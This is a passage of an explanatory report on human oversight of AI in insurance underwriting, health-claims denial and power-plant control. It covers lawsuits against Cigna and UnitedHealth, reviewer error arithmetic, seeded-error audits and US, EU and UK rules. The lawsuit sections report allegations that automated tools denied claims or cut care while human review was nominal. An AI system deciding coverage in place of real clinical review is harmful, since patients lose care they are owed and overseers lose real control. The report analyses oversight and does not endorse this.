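In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. He also dismissed three plaintiffs because, by Cigna's account, PxDx had not evaluated their claims, according to Courthouse News. Two named plaintiffs remained after another left the case under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August. By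 24 August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to a second *Joint Stipulation* (2026), which also mentions a parallel class action in Connecticut. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked the California court on 30 October to approve a class of 3 million members.

If the average of 1.2 seconds is right, most of these reviews can't have been real checks, since nobody can read a medical file in that time. The denials could still have been correct, because a correct rule would produce correct denials even if the doctor added nothing.

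In a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, patients and the estates of deceased patients allege that the company used a tool called nH Predict in place of doctors to end coverage. The tool, from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, predicts how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains that the surviving claims are for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. UnitedHealth calls the claim that nH Predict makes coverage decisions a "faulty premise", and the court left that question for later.

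The same order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The rise fits the allegation but does not prove it, because stricter instructions to staff could have caused the same increase.

Posts about the UnitedHealth lawsuit often mention a "90% error rate". HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, written by a critic of the industry, says the complaint bases this figure on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so out of 10,000 denials, about 20 would be appealed and 18 reversed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the other 9,980 denials may have a much lower error rate, though nobody has measured it.

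Pressure on staff may matter more than the tool's accuracy. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the health news site STAT that managers told clinical employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected. UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only as a guide. If the target applied to each patient, a reviewer would have almost no room to disagree, because 1% of a 20-day stay is about five hours. A target for the average stay would leave more room.

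The March order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool's development, the company's internal AI review board and staff incentives, but not the source code. In May, the magistrate judge gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask to represent a class, and said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*).

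Those dates may have changed. On 1 September she let UnitedHealth amend its answer and asked both sides to propose new deadlines (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). The amendment adds a filed-rate defence, which limits lawsuits over prices a regulator has accepted (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). Georgetown Law lists a further scheduling order dated 18 September.

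### Adjusting the agent to the operator

NuHF-Claw, a research system from Tsinghua University, is meant to adjust an agent's help to what a nuclear operator can handle. One part of the system links written procedures to the buttons and menus on the control-room screens. Another simulates how an operator would search the screens, remember steps and click, to estimate how long the task will take and how demanding it will be. A language model estimates the chance of a human error, and a "safety gate" combines these estimates. When the risk is low, the system may help the operator navigate the screens. When the operator seems overloaded or an error seems likely, the system can only suggest actions and explain them, and the operator must approve each one.

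This keeps the person in charge, but the request for approval comes when the operator has the least attention to spare. The risk estimate can also take up to 150 seconds in complex situations, and the operator in the earlier boiler example had only three minutes to spare.

The tests so far are small. Xiao and colleagues recruited graduate students in nuclear science to carry out a reactor shutdown on a full-scale simulator, with a bonus for speed. They report three participants in one place and six in another. Six fits better with their three hours of data, since each person took 20 to 40 minutes. They say the predicted times closely matched the students' recorded actions and that questionnaires supported the workload estimates.

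The system inferred mental load from a model of the task rather than measuring it directly. The researchers did not compare students with and without the system's help, so it remains unknown whether the help prevents errors. They leave eye tracking and brain recordings for future work and plan trials with working control-room crews.

### Whether supervision adds safety

People also make mistakes, and unlike software, they get tired at night. The radiologists in the mammography study got nearly one case in five wrong even when they were shown correct suggestions. Poor supervision is therefore not enough reason to return all the work to people.

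Whether a reviewer helps depends on how many errors they remove and how many they add. Let p be the agent's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and f the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes:

error rate after review = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

Suppose an underwriting agent is wrong in 4% of cases and a human reviewer wrongly changes 1% of its correct decisions. If the reviewer catches half of the agent's errors, the final error rate is about 3%. If the reviewer catches only a fifth, it is about 4.2%, which is worse than no review. If the agent improves and is wrong in only 1% of cases, the same reviewer would need to catch 99% of its errors to break even. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, so an insurer should weight them by cost.

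An insurer could test supervision by randomly assigning similar applications to an agent alone, to underwriters alone, or to an agent with underwriters reviewing its decisions. Reviewers should have their normal workload, and independent experts should judge the outcomes without knowing who made each decision. Comparing the agent's results with and without review would show what supervision adds, and comparing both with the results of underwriters alone would show whether automation is an improvement.

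A power company would need to run the same comparison on a simulator, because it can't randomly leave a dangerous plant unsupervised. Crews would face the same faults with and without the agent, and the agent would also fail in some runs. The company would record how often and how fast the simulated plant returned to a safe state.

### Sampling and seeded errors

Besides sampling the cases its agent accepted, an insurer should sample cases that a reviewer approved, to find what the reviewer missed. The underwriters who redo the sampled cases should not see the original decisions, or automation bias will affect the audit too.

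If 2% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 149 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.98^149). For an error that affects only one policy in 1,000, perhaps because it occurs only with daycares, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000. Auditors should therefore take extra cases from unusual types of business, and count them separately so that they do not distort the overall error rate. In a plant, an engineer can sample the agent's setpoint changes and compare them with independent measurements, but this finds errors only after any damage has happened.

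Sampling measures the final decisions. A company can measure its reviewers by seeding the review queue with cases that contain known mistakes and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airport security similarly inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. An insurer would have to ensure that no seeded case could become a real policy.

Suppose the insurer adds 12 seeded cases a day to its 1,200 referrals, so each of the six reviewers gets two a day, or 40 over 20 working days. A reviewer who caught 26 of them has a measured catch rate of 65%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 50% to 80%. The results are better for judging the review process as a whole than for ranking individual reviewers.

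Planting more errors to test reviewers would make the measure of their vigilance more precise but less realistic. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers who meet a planted error in every other case will therefore look more vigilant than they are in ordinary work. The planted errors also need to resemble the agent's real ones, such as a plausible but wrong turnover figure, because obvious errors like a misspelt name are too easy to spot.

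Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. An insurer can reduce this risk by telling reviewers that the queue contains test cases and revealing each one after the decision. In a power plant, deliberate false readings and bad advice belong in the simulator, where a missed error does no damage and the operator gets practice.

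## Rules for insurers that automate underwriting

In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, an insurer may let software decide at least some applications without a person checking each one. The rules differ in what the insurer must document and tell the applicant, who can inspect the system, and whether a refused applicant can demand a human review.

### The American model bulletin

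US states regulate insurance themselves and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI, a template that each state's insurance commissioner can issue. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that roughly half the states have issued it.

The bulletin explains how existing laws against unfair trade practices and unfair discrimination apply to AI, and creates no new law. Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus* (2026) summarises the NAIC's view that those laws apply whether a person, an algorithm or a vendor makes the decision.

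Under the bulletin, an insurer should have a written programme for governing its AI and a way of telling consumers that it uses AI. It should also keep records of its models, data, tests and vendors that a commissioner can request in an examination. The bulletin does not require a person to approve each decision, but the extent of human involvement is one factor in how strict the insurer's controls should be. An agent that refuses applicants on its own therefore needs more testing than one that drafts recommendations for an underwriter.

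### What examiners can ask

The AI Risk Evaluation Supplement is a set of optional questions that state examiners can use to check whether an insurer follows such a programme. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* stresses that it is not a certification, a rating system or a new insurance law. Twelve states began piloting it in March 2026, some in examinations they had already planned and others as a separate questionnaire. Hilton (2025), in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, reported that ten insurers were due to take part. A state could make participation mandatory, according to Mondaq's *What To Do If You Receive An NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026).

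The NAIC issued version 5.0 for comment on 31 August. An examiner using it would first ask how many AI systems the insurer has in each part of its business, and how many of the models that affect consumers are generative or agentic. If the answers suggest high risk, the examiner can ask for details of individual models, including their limitations, last test and the data they use. The examiner can also ask whether a person is in the loop, how the insurer finds and corrects errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system.

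Two more drafts followed. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) reports that the latest one drops a separate question about agentic AI. It also drops a question that industry groups had opposed, on testing for proxies. Losing the proxy question is a setback because proxies such as postcodes can hide discrimination. Examiners can still ask about testing in general, but insurers are less likely to volunteer a proxy test if nobody requests one.

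Version 7.0 has stricter standards for human review. Examiners should consider whether reviewers have real authority to change a decision, whether they are qualified to judge the tool, and whether the insurer can show that review works, for instance with its override rate. An override rate is hard to interpret alone. If reviewers change 2% of decisions, they may be catching every error from an agent that is wrong 2% of the time, or only a fifth of the errors from an agent that is wrong 10% of the time. Adding known errors to the review queue would help distinguish these cases.

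The NAIC planned to adopt version 7.0 at its fall meeting, held in Dallas from 14 to 17 November (Dechert, *NAIC Fall Meeting*, 2026). Legal 500's article, dated the day after the meeting ended, still describes adoption as a plan and reports no vote. Version 7.0 is best treated as a draft until the NAIC confirms the result. States can question insurers about AI either way, because existing examination law gives them that power.

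Examiners will probably find more assurances than records of human oversight. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, told regulators in August that the answer he hears most consistently is that a human is in the loop. According to the NAIC's minutes, he hears most of this in conversation and has seen little documentation. He added that insurers typically say they do not use AI for underwriting, or monitor it if they do, and that agentic systems are mostly in early pilots. His evidence is informal, but it fits the lack of any public confirmation that agents bind complex risks alone.

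The states will keep the answers confidential, so the Supplement may tell regulators how well underwriting agents work without telling anyone else.

### Discrimination rules in New York and Colorado

New York's Department of Financial Services issued Circular Letter No. 7 in July 2024, which covers AI and outside consumer data in underwriting and pricing. No later guidance appears to have replaced it. The department expects an insurer to test whether its system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer needs a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for the difference, and even then has to look for a less discriminatory method that would meet the same need. The insurer should repeat the tests regularly and whenever it makes a material change.

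The letter suggests several statistical measures but sets no pass mark, and the choice of measure can change the impression. In the earlier example of two districts, the agent refused 8.8% of minority owners and 5.2% of the others. One of the suggested measures, the adverse impact ratio, compares how often each group gets a favourable result:

adverse impact ratio = 91.2% / 94.8% = 0.96

That looks close to equal, and it is well above the 0.8 that American employment regulators use as a rule of thumb. Another suggested measure compares the odds of refusal:

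odds ratio = (8.8 / 91.2) / (5.2 / 94.8) = 1.76

By this measure, minority owners' odds of refusal are 76% higher. Both figures are correct, but when an agent accepts nearly everyone, the first stays near 1 even if almost all the refusals fall on one group. An insurer should therefore report both.

Colorado went further in 2021 by passing a statute that bars insurers from using outside consumer data, or models that rely on it, in ways that discriminate unfairly by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics. Governance rules under that law have applied to life insurers since 2023, and the state extended them to car and health insurers in 2025. The rules require insurers to keep an inventory of models, document their testing and report regularly to the state. Colorado also drafted a detailed test for life insurers in 2023 but does not appear to have adopted it. The draft called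 for further investigation if approval rates differed significantly and by at least five percentage points. The two-district example, with a gap of 3.6 points, would have passed.

A separate Colorado law, which replaced the state's 2024 AI act, covers automated decisions in many industries. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state adopted detailed rules for the law on 19 November. After an adverse decision, a company must give the consumer further information within 30 days. The consumer can ask to correct the data and to have a person reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. A company that declines must justify the refusal with specific evidence.

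The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although a federal court order temporarily restricts its enforcement. How far it applies to insurers is less clear. The 2024 act treated an insurer as compliant if it followed the state's insurance rules on AI. The National Law Review article, written for lenders and debt collectors, does not discuss whether the new law does the same.

### The European Union

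The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on uses it lists as high-risk. These include AI for assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, as well as some uses in critical infrastructure. The category therefore covers an agent that underwrites a life policy, but not one that underwrites the bakery's fire and liability cover.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also requires the provider to help them stay aware of automation bias. None of this requires an underwriter to approve each decision, so an insurer could let an agent work overnight and still comply, as long as the people responsible for it can detect problems and intervene in time.

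As the system's user, the insurer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. A refused applicant can request an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

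The EU has postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. That could give insurers a reason to install an agent early, though it is unclear whether replacing the agent's language model would count as a significant change. If it does, few agents will stay exempt for long, because developers retire old models every year or two.

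In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published an opinion on AI governance that covers insurers outside the high-risk category. It is addressed to national supervisors and explains how existing insurance law applies to AI. Insurers should first assess how much harm a system could do, then set proportionate controls for fairness, data, records, explanations, human oversight and security. For the bakery's insurer, this opinion matters more than the AI Act. It leaves the insurer a good deal of discretion because it sets no maximum error rate for agents and doesn't reserve any class of decision for a person.

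The strictest European limit on unattended underwriting is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An insurer can make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the insurer relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant has the right to human intervention, to give their view and to contest the decision.

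The rules are stricter for decisions that use health data, for which an insurer generally needs explicit consent unless a law permits the decision for reasons of substantial public interest. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so a bakery owner who trades under her own name may have these rights, while an incorporated bakery does not.

An insurer cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a nominal reviewer. European data-protection authorities say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The 1.2-second reviews reported at Cigna would be very unlikely to meet that standard.

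### The United Kingdom

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers' conduct, has no rules specific to AI. TLT's *Automated Decisions, Human Consequences* (2026), an article by a law firm that advises insurers, explains how the general rules apply. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and it applies equally to automated and human decisions. A firm that trains an agent on records of past mis-selling could breach the duty if the agent steers customers towards the same unsuitable products.

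Senior managers are personally accountable for the parts of the business they run, and TLT says the FCA expects one of them to be clearly responsible for AI systems. That manager's liability for a mistake usually depends on whether he or she took reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager who had never asked how often the agent was wrong would struggle to show that.

TLT also draws lessons from a September FCA review of advanced AI and cyber security. It warns that a system can produce decisions faster than staff can check them, and advises firms to measure that gap before they expand the system's use. The advice is sensible, but applying a cyber security review to selling insurance is TLT's own interpretation.

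Britain loosened its rule on automated decisions in February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Firms can now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data. They no longer have to show that automation is necessary for a contract or obtain explicit consent. They must still tell people about such decisions, let them respond, and provide human intervention on request.

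Decisions that use health data remain more restricted, so the change helps car insurers more than life insurers. The FCA can demand information from an insurer or commission an independent expert's report on its systems. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data-protection law, can also investigate.

### A refused life policy in New York and in Germany

Suppose a 42-year-old teacher applies for life insurance. She takes propranolol for migraine, but doctors also prescribe it for heart conditions. The insurer's AI agent treats the drug as a sign of heart disease and refuses her overnight, without an underwriter opening the file. If she applied in New York, the agent found the drug in a prescription report from a data company. If she applied in Germany, it found the drug in a doctor's report that she had agreed to release.

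| Question | New York | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| May the agent refuse her alone? | Yes, if the refusal does not discriminate unlawfully | In practice, only with her explicit consent |
| What must the insurer tell her? | The reasons, the source of the data, and how to get and dispute the prescription report | That the decision was automated, and how the system used her data |
| Can she insist that a person look again? | No general right | Yes |
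| What must the insurer document? | Its AI governance and its discrimination tests | A data-protection impact assessment, with AI Act logs and a fundamental-rights assessment from December 2027 |
| Who can inspect the system? | The Department of Financial Services | The insurance supervisor, BaFin, and the data-protection authority |

In New York, much of her protection comes from the notice. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, the insurer must name the company that supplied the report, and she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. But she does take propranolol, as the report says, so correcting the data would not fix the agent's mistaken inference. The circular letter helps more, because under it the insurer is expected to give specific reasons and can't withhold them because a vendor's algorithm is secret. She can send a letter from her doctor if the notice mentions suspected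 heart disease, but she may never discover the mistake if the only reason given is "medical history". The insurer does not have to have a person reconsider the decision, although she can complain to the department.

In Germany the applicant can contest the refusal, and a person with the power to reverse it must review the case. German law has an exception for some automated insurance decisions, but it covers claims under an existing policy, not applications. The insurer therefore depends on her consent, which must be freely given. If she could apply only through the agent, a court might well find that she had no real choice. A safer design would offer a human underwriter from the start.

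She can also ask how the agent reached its decision. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data, and that a formula alone is not enough. Such an explanation may be difficult to provide with a language model, because the reasons it gives for its decision may be wrong. A log showing that the agent found propranolol, recorded "heart disease" and then applied a rule against heart disease would be better evidence than the model's explanation.

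An insurer could avoid most of these problems by letting the agent accept applicants but sending every refusal to an underwriter. If the agent refused 5% of 10,000 applications, underwriters would have 500 files to review. At 45 minutes and $60 per file, the reviews would cost $30,000, or $3 per application. An insurer that considered only cost would hardly ever review a refusal, as the earlier referral threshold showed. German law in effect makes insurers give some weight to the harm a refusal does to the applicant.

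### When a vendor built the agent

Now suppose that the life insurer bought its agent from a software company, which built it on another company's language model. The insurer remains responsible to the teacher and to its regulator in all these places. It is less clear what the other two companies owe them. (Who pays for a resulting loss is a separate question.)

Under the GDPR, the vendor of an underwriting agent might count as the decision-maker. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was itself making an automated decision when it calculated a score on which a lender relied heavily. A vendor that only runs an agent on the insurer's instructions is in a different position, because it normally processes data on the insurer's behalf. But some vendors could combine data from many insurers and sell a verdict on each applicant, which looks more like SCHUFA's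 business. If the insurer nearly always follows that verdict, the applicant may have rights against both companies.

The AI Act has a similar problem with roles. The vendor is normally the provider, so it must produce the technical documentation. An insurer can become the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or adapts a general assistant to underwrite life insurance. Adding its own guidelines is probably ordinary use, but connecting a general-purpose model to medical records and letting it refuse applicants probably makes the insurer the provider. Many projects will fall between these cases, and an insurer that takes on the provider's duties may lack the information about the model needed to fulfil them.

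American regulators currently oversee vendors mainly through insurers. Under version 7.0 of the Supplement, an examiner may ask how an insurer gets enough evidence to monitor a vendor's model and how it learns about material changes. Imsirovic told the regulators that insurers can find it hard to obtain the rights to test a vendor's system and to receive notice of important updates. A small insurer that buys from a large software company has little power to demand these rights.

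Even with such rights, the parties may disagree about what counts as a change. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models, without retraining, performed 59% better on simulated cyberattacks when given ten times the computing budget. Similarly, a vendor could give an underwriting agent more attempts at each file, or access to another database, without changing the model. An insurer that retests only when the model's version number changes would miss such changes to the agent.

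In Britain, the vendor may also need a licence, because arranging insurance is a regulated activity. TLT notes that lawmakers designed this concept for human intermediaries and that the FCA has not given definitive guidance on AI recommendations. Companies therefore have to decide for themselves whether they are arranging insurance, and a vendor whose agent helps to conclude contracts could operate under lighter supervision than a human broker doing the same work.

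The NAIC is considering more direct oversight. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) reports a proposal for a registry of companies that supply AI models and data to insurers. Mondaq says a model law on such vendors may follow in 2026 or 2027. A registry could show regulators that 30 insurers depend on the same underwriting agent, which no single insurer can see. To trace the teacher's refusal to a fault that affected the other 29 insurers, regulators would also need to know which version of the agent each insurer was running that night.

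## Rules for power plants that automate control

Most rules on unattended plants are older than AI agents and do not mention them. They specify who must be present and what must happen when normal control fails, so they apply to a learned controller much as they do to a PID loop.

### Boilers without constant supervision

A steam boiler can explode if it runs low on water while the burner stays on, so boilers traditionally had an attendant who watched the water level. Two European standards, EN 12952 for the water-tube boilers in large power stations and EN 12953 for smaller shell boilers, describe equipment that can take over much of this job.

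The most important device is the limiter. While a controller regulates the boiler's water level, a limiter acts only if the water falls to a fixed minimum, when it cuts off the heat and locks the burner out until a person resets it. An unattended boiler can therefore shut itself down, but an agent should not be able to restart it after a safety shutdown.

Boilers without constant supervision generally need two low-water limiters that are independent of each other and of the level controller. If all three shared a sensor that read too high, the controller would let the water run low and neither limiter would react.

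National rules usually determine how long a boiler can run without an attendant. In Germany, a technical rule called TRD 604 made 24 and 72 hours the customary intervals. Germany has since withdrawn the rule, but boiler makers still design for both intervals. At the end of each interval, a trained attendant has to check the boiler. Boilers designed for 72 hours typically also need automatic water-quality monitoring, because salts or oil in the water can do serious damage over three days.

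Regular checks matter because a limiter can fail without any visible sign. Suppose one fails this way once in 50 years on average. If the attendant tests it every 72 hours, a failure lasts 36 hours on average before someone finds it, so the limiter is out of action about 0.008% of the time (36 / 438,000 hours). If the attendant tests it once a year, it is out of action about 1% of the time. An agent that controls the water level better might make the limiters act less often, but better control does not show that the limiters still work.

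### Certifying a learned component

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to a hazard. The main international standard is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 adapts it for process plants. Both grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A SIL 2 function that rarely has to act fails between one in 100 and one in 1,000 times when needed. For SIL 3, the range is one in 1,000 to one in 10,000.

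A plant owner can use an uncertified agent for normal control, but may then need a more reliable safety system. IEC 61511 does not let the owner assume that an ordinary control system causes dangerous situations less often than once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Suppose the owner will accept one accident every 5,000 years. If the control system causes a dangerous situation every 11 years, the safety system can fail in at most about one of every 440 such situations, which requires safety integrity level (SIL) 2. If an agent causes one every year, the safety system can fail in at most one of every 5,000, which requires SIL 3.

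Putting a learned component inside the safety system is much harder. Engineers can estimate how often a relay breaks, but they can't estimate software failures the same way because software doesn't wear out. The standards therefore regulate software development. Engineers must specify what the software should do, trace the design back to that specification and test it at each stage. A learned component is hard to develop this way because engineers often train a model when they can't write a complete specification, and no individual number inside the model corresponds to a requirement. Retraining can also change any part of the model's behaviour, so engineers have to repeat much of the testing.

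Testing alone would take about 3,000 failure-free trials, all resembling real emergencies, to show with 95% confidence that a component fails less than once in 1,000 times. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI for fault correction at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, is more open to AI and discusses using conventional software to supervise a learned component. However, the report is only guidance, and a plant can't obtain a certificate against it.

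### Who must be at a reactor's controls

US nuclear rules require a person, rather than software, to operate a reactor's controls. Under the main operating rule, 10 CFR 50.54, only licensed operators and supervised trainees may manipulate the controls, which are defined as any mechanism that directly affects the reactor's power or its chain reaction. A licensed operator must be present at the controls whenever the reactor is running. A site with one running power reactor needs at least two senior operators and two other operators on each shift.

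The older rules also restrict automation that doesn't involve AI. The law firm K&L Gates writes that 10 CFR 50.54 does not allow load following, in which a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals. The fictional gas plant did this when the grid operator asked for 350 MW.

A newer set of rules, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the American Action Forum (2026), a policy institute. Developers can choose it instead of the older rules. Part 53 permits load following under certain conditions. It also lets developers propose their own staffing based on analysis, which would require an exemption under the older rules.

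Part 53 also creates a category called "self-reliant-mitigation facilities". According to the law firm Perkins Coie, these plants must meet the safety criteria without relying on human action to deal with accidents. They can use "generally licensed" operators instead of operators whom the NRC licenses individually.

That fits a reactor that cools itself by natural circulation, but it is a poor argument for trusting an AI controller. If the safety case replaced a human response with an agent's, the developer would have to show that the agent was reliable enough, and learned components are difficult to certify. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, notes that Part 53 also calls for a plant to keep its risk analysis up to date and control changes throughout its life. Retraining a controller that mattered to safety would presumably count as such a change.

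### What approval an AI-run reactor would need

The NRC's AI strategic plan calls its autonomy levels "notional" and says only that higher levels may require greater scrutiny. The levels are not an approval process, and documents in the plan's series are not legally binding. The last column of the table is therefore an interpretation of the general licensing rules for an existing US power reactor.

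| Use of AI | NRC level | Likely approval |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting maintenance reports | 1 | None in advance |
| Recommending a rod movement that an operator checks and carries out | 2 | The owner's own safety evaluation, and NRC approval if the change affects the licensed safety analysis enough |
| Moving rods while a licensed operator watches | 3 | Almost certainly a licence amendment |
| Running the reactor with nobody at the controls | 4 | A licence amendment and exemptions from the operator rules |

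The developer of a new reactor could apply under Part 53 and justify automation from the start. The plant would probably still need operators, even if they were generally licensed and worked off-site. The NRC does not appear to have approved level 3 or 4 AI control for any power reactor. PUR-1 is a research reactor, so it is not an exception.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has begun to look for places where its guidance does not fit AI. It says it published an assessment of the gaps in October 2024 and discussed them at a public workshop in September 2025. One gap is in guidance on keeping control rooms habitable, with clean air and low radiation. Nuclear Engineering International reports that if a plant ran autonomously, this guidance might need to focus on protecting equipment instead. Another gap, in periodic testing and monitoring, matters more for safety because a learned controller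 can lose accuracy as the plant ages.

NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the agency was also working on a licensing framework for microreactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*. The financial case for operating without staff on site is strongest for these very small reactors.

Some reactors may not need an NRC licence. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a critical report by Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, describes a pilot programme in which the Department of Energy authorises reactors itself. The two agencies have agreed that if such a design later goes to the NRC, the review will focus on new risks or safety issues, such as design changes. The NRC could therefore scrutinise an autonomous control system less if the department had accepted it than if it had been submitted to the NRC first.

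### Grid and cybersecurity rules

A power plant also has to protect the grid it supplies. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the United States and much of Canada. One standard requires the people who balance supply and demand or direct the transmission network in real time to hold a NERC certificate, so a grid company can't simply replace them with an agent. Staff at an individual power plant need training but not this certificate.

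NERC's cybersecurity standards are stricter for equipment that could do more damage. Control systems at a site of 1,500 MW or more can be classed as medium-impact, while those at the fictional 350 MW plant would normally be low-impact. Owners of medium-impact systems must put the controls behind a protected network boundary, restrict remote access, and authorise and record software changes.

A computer generally falls under these rules if its failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. An agent that changes a large plant's setpoints from a vendor's cloud service could meet that test, and the owner would then have to make the vendor's servers comply with the rules too. An agent that only receives a copy of the data and advises operators probably wouldn't meet the test.

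The rules are less suited to a remote agent that runs many small plants. If an agent controlled twenty 100 MW plants, one bad update could affect 2,000 MW of generation. NERC has stricter rules for control centres that manage this much generation, but it has long defined a control centre as a facility that hosts operating personnel, so it is unclear whether a server room without operators would qualify.

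NERC's binding standards were not written for AI. In December 2025, CISA published joint guidance with Australian, British, Canadian, German and other agencies that covers AI but is not binding. It recommends that owners of industrial plants understand the risks of AI, decide whether they need it at all, govern and test it, and keep human oversight and a safe fallback. It also warns against letting language models make safety decisions. Ignoring that warning would not in itself break any rule, but a plant owner who did so would have trouble defending the decision after an accident.

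The advice concerns safety decisions, but a language model can affect safety without making one. For example, if a model drafts a maintenance schedule and leaves out a limiter test, a broken limiter may go unrepaired for longer, even though no one asked the model to make a safety decision. Owners would need to trace where a model's output goes before relying on the distinction between safety decisions and other tasks.

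### When the EU treats plant AI as high-risk

The EU's AI Act lists AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, or in some other critical infrastructure. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

An AI system that decides when to shut off a burner is clearly a safety component. A combustion optimiser that saves coal within fixed limits, while a separate system protects the boiler, probably isn't, because if it fails, the plant burns more coal than it needs to. Software that plans market bids or predicts when a pump will need repair is usually even less likely to be one.

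A learned controller for steam temperature is harder to classify. Its purpose is efficient operation, but overheated steam can burst a pipe. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, describe safety components as systems that protect infrastructure directly but are not necessary for it to function. This seems to exclude a controller the plant needs to run. The Act's definition is broader and also covers components whose failure is dangerous. An independent limiter helps here too, because the owner can argue that a failed controller would stop the plant without endangering anyone.

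AI in a boiler can also be high-risk because boilers are pressure equipment, which has its own EU safety law. AI that serves as a safety component of such equipment is high-risk if that law requires an outside body to assess the equipment. A low-water limiter that uses machine learning would probably qualify.

High-risk AI in power plants has to meet the same design requirements as AI for life insurance, including human oversight under Article 14, but the public gets fewer rights. Operators of critical infrastructure do not have to assess the effect on fundamental rights, and people affected by a decision have no right under the Act to an explanation. This makes some sense, because a control system doesn't usually make decisions about individuals. But residents near a plant will depend on regulators to find out how the plant uses AI.

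### New York's inventory of utility AI

On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies and procedures. The commission will then compare these with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks. The inquiry starts with the utilities' own accounts, although Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* calls it an audit.

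The order defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. That would cover a learned controller as well as a chatbot. The commission's concerns include hallucinations, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", a tendency to fail when conditions change.

The first reports were due within 60 days, by about 16 November. Utilities must then report twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). No findings appear to be public yet. The commission plans to use the reports to decide what further rules it needs.

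The utilities have so far said little publicly about control, and none of the AI uses described here changes a setpoint. Consolidated Edison told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and spotting equipment problems early. National Grid told WXXI News that it would provide the inventory and that it has controls to protect customer data. According to the order, the New York Power Authority uses AI to analyse drone data on vegetation.

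The inventory may contain more information about power lines than about power plants, because most of New York's private utilities sold their large power stations when the state opened its electricity market to competition in the late 1990s. An order to utilities may not apply to the companies that now own those stations.

In October, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel asked the state's utility regulator to open a similar review, which may ask about power plants more directly. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that they want details of each AI system, including maintenance technology in power plants, as well as its level of human oversight and any outside vendors. Tong said the public does not know how much utilities use AI.

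### The case for flexible rules

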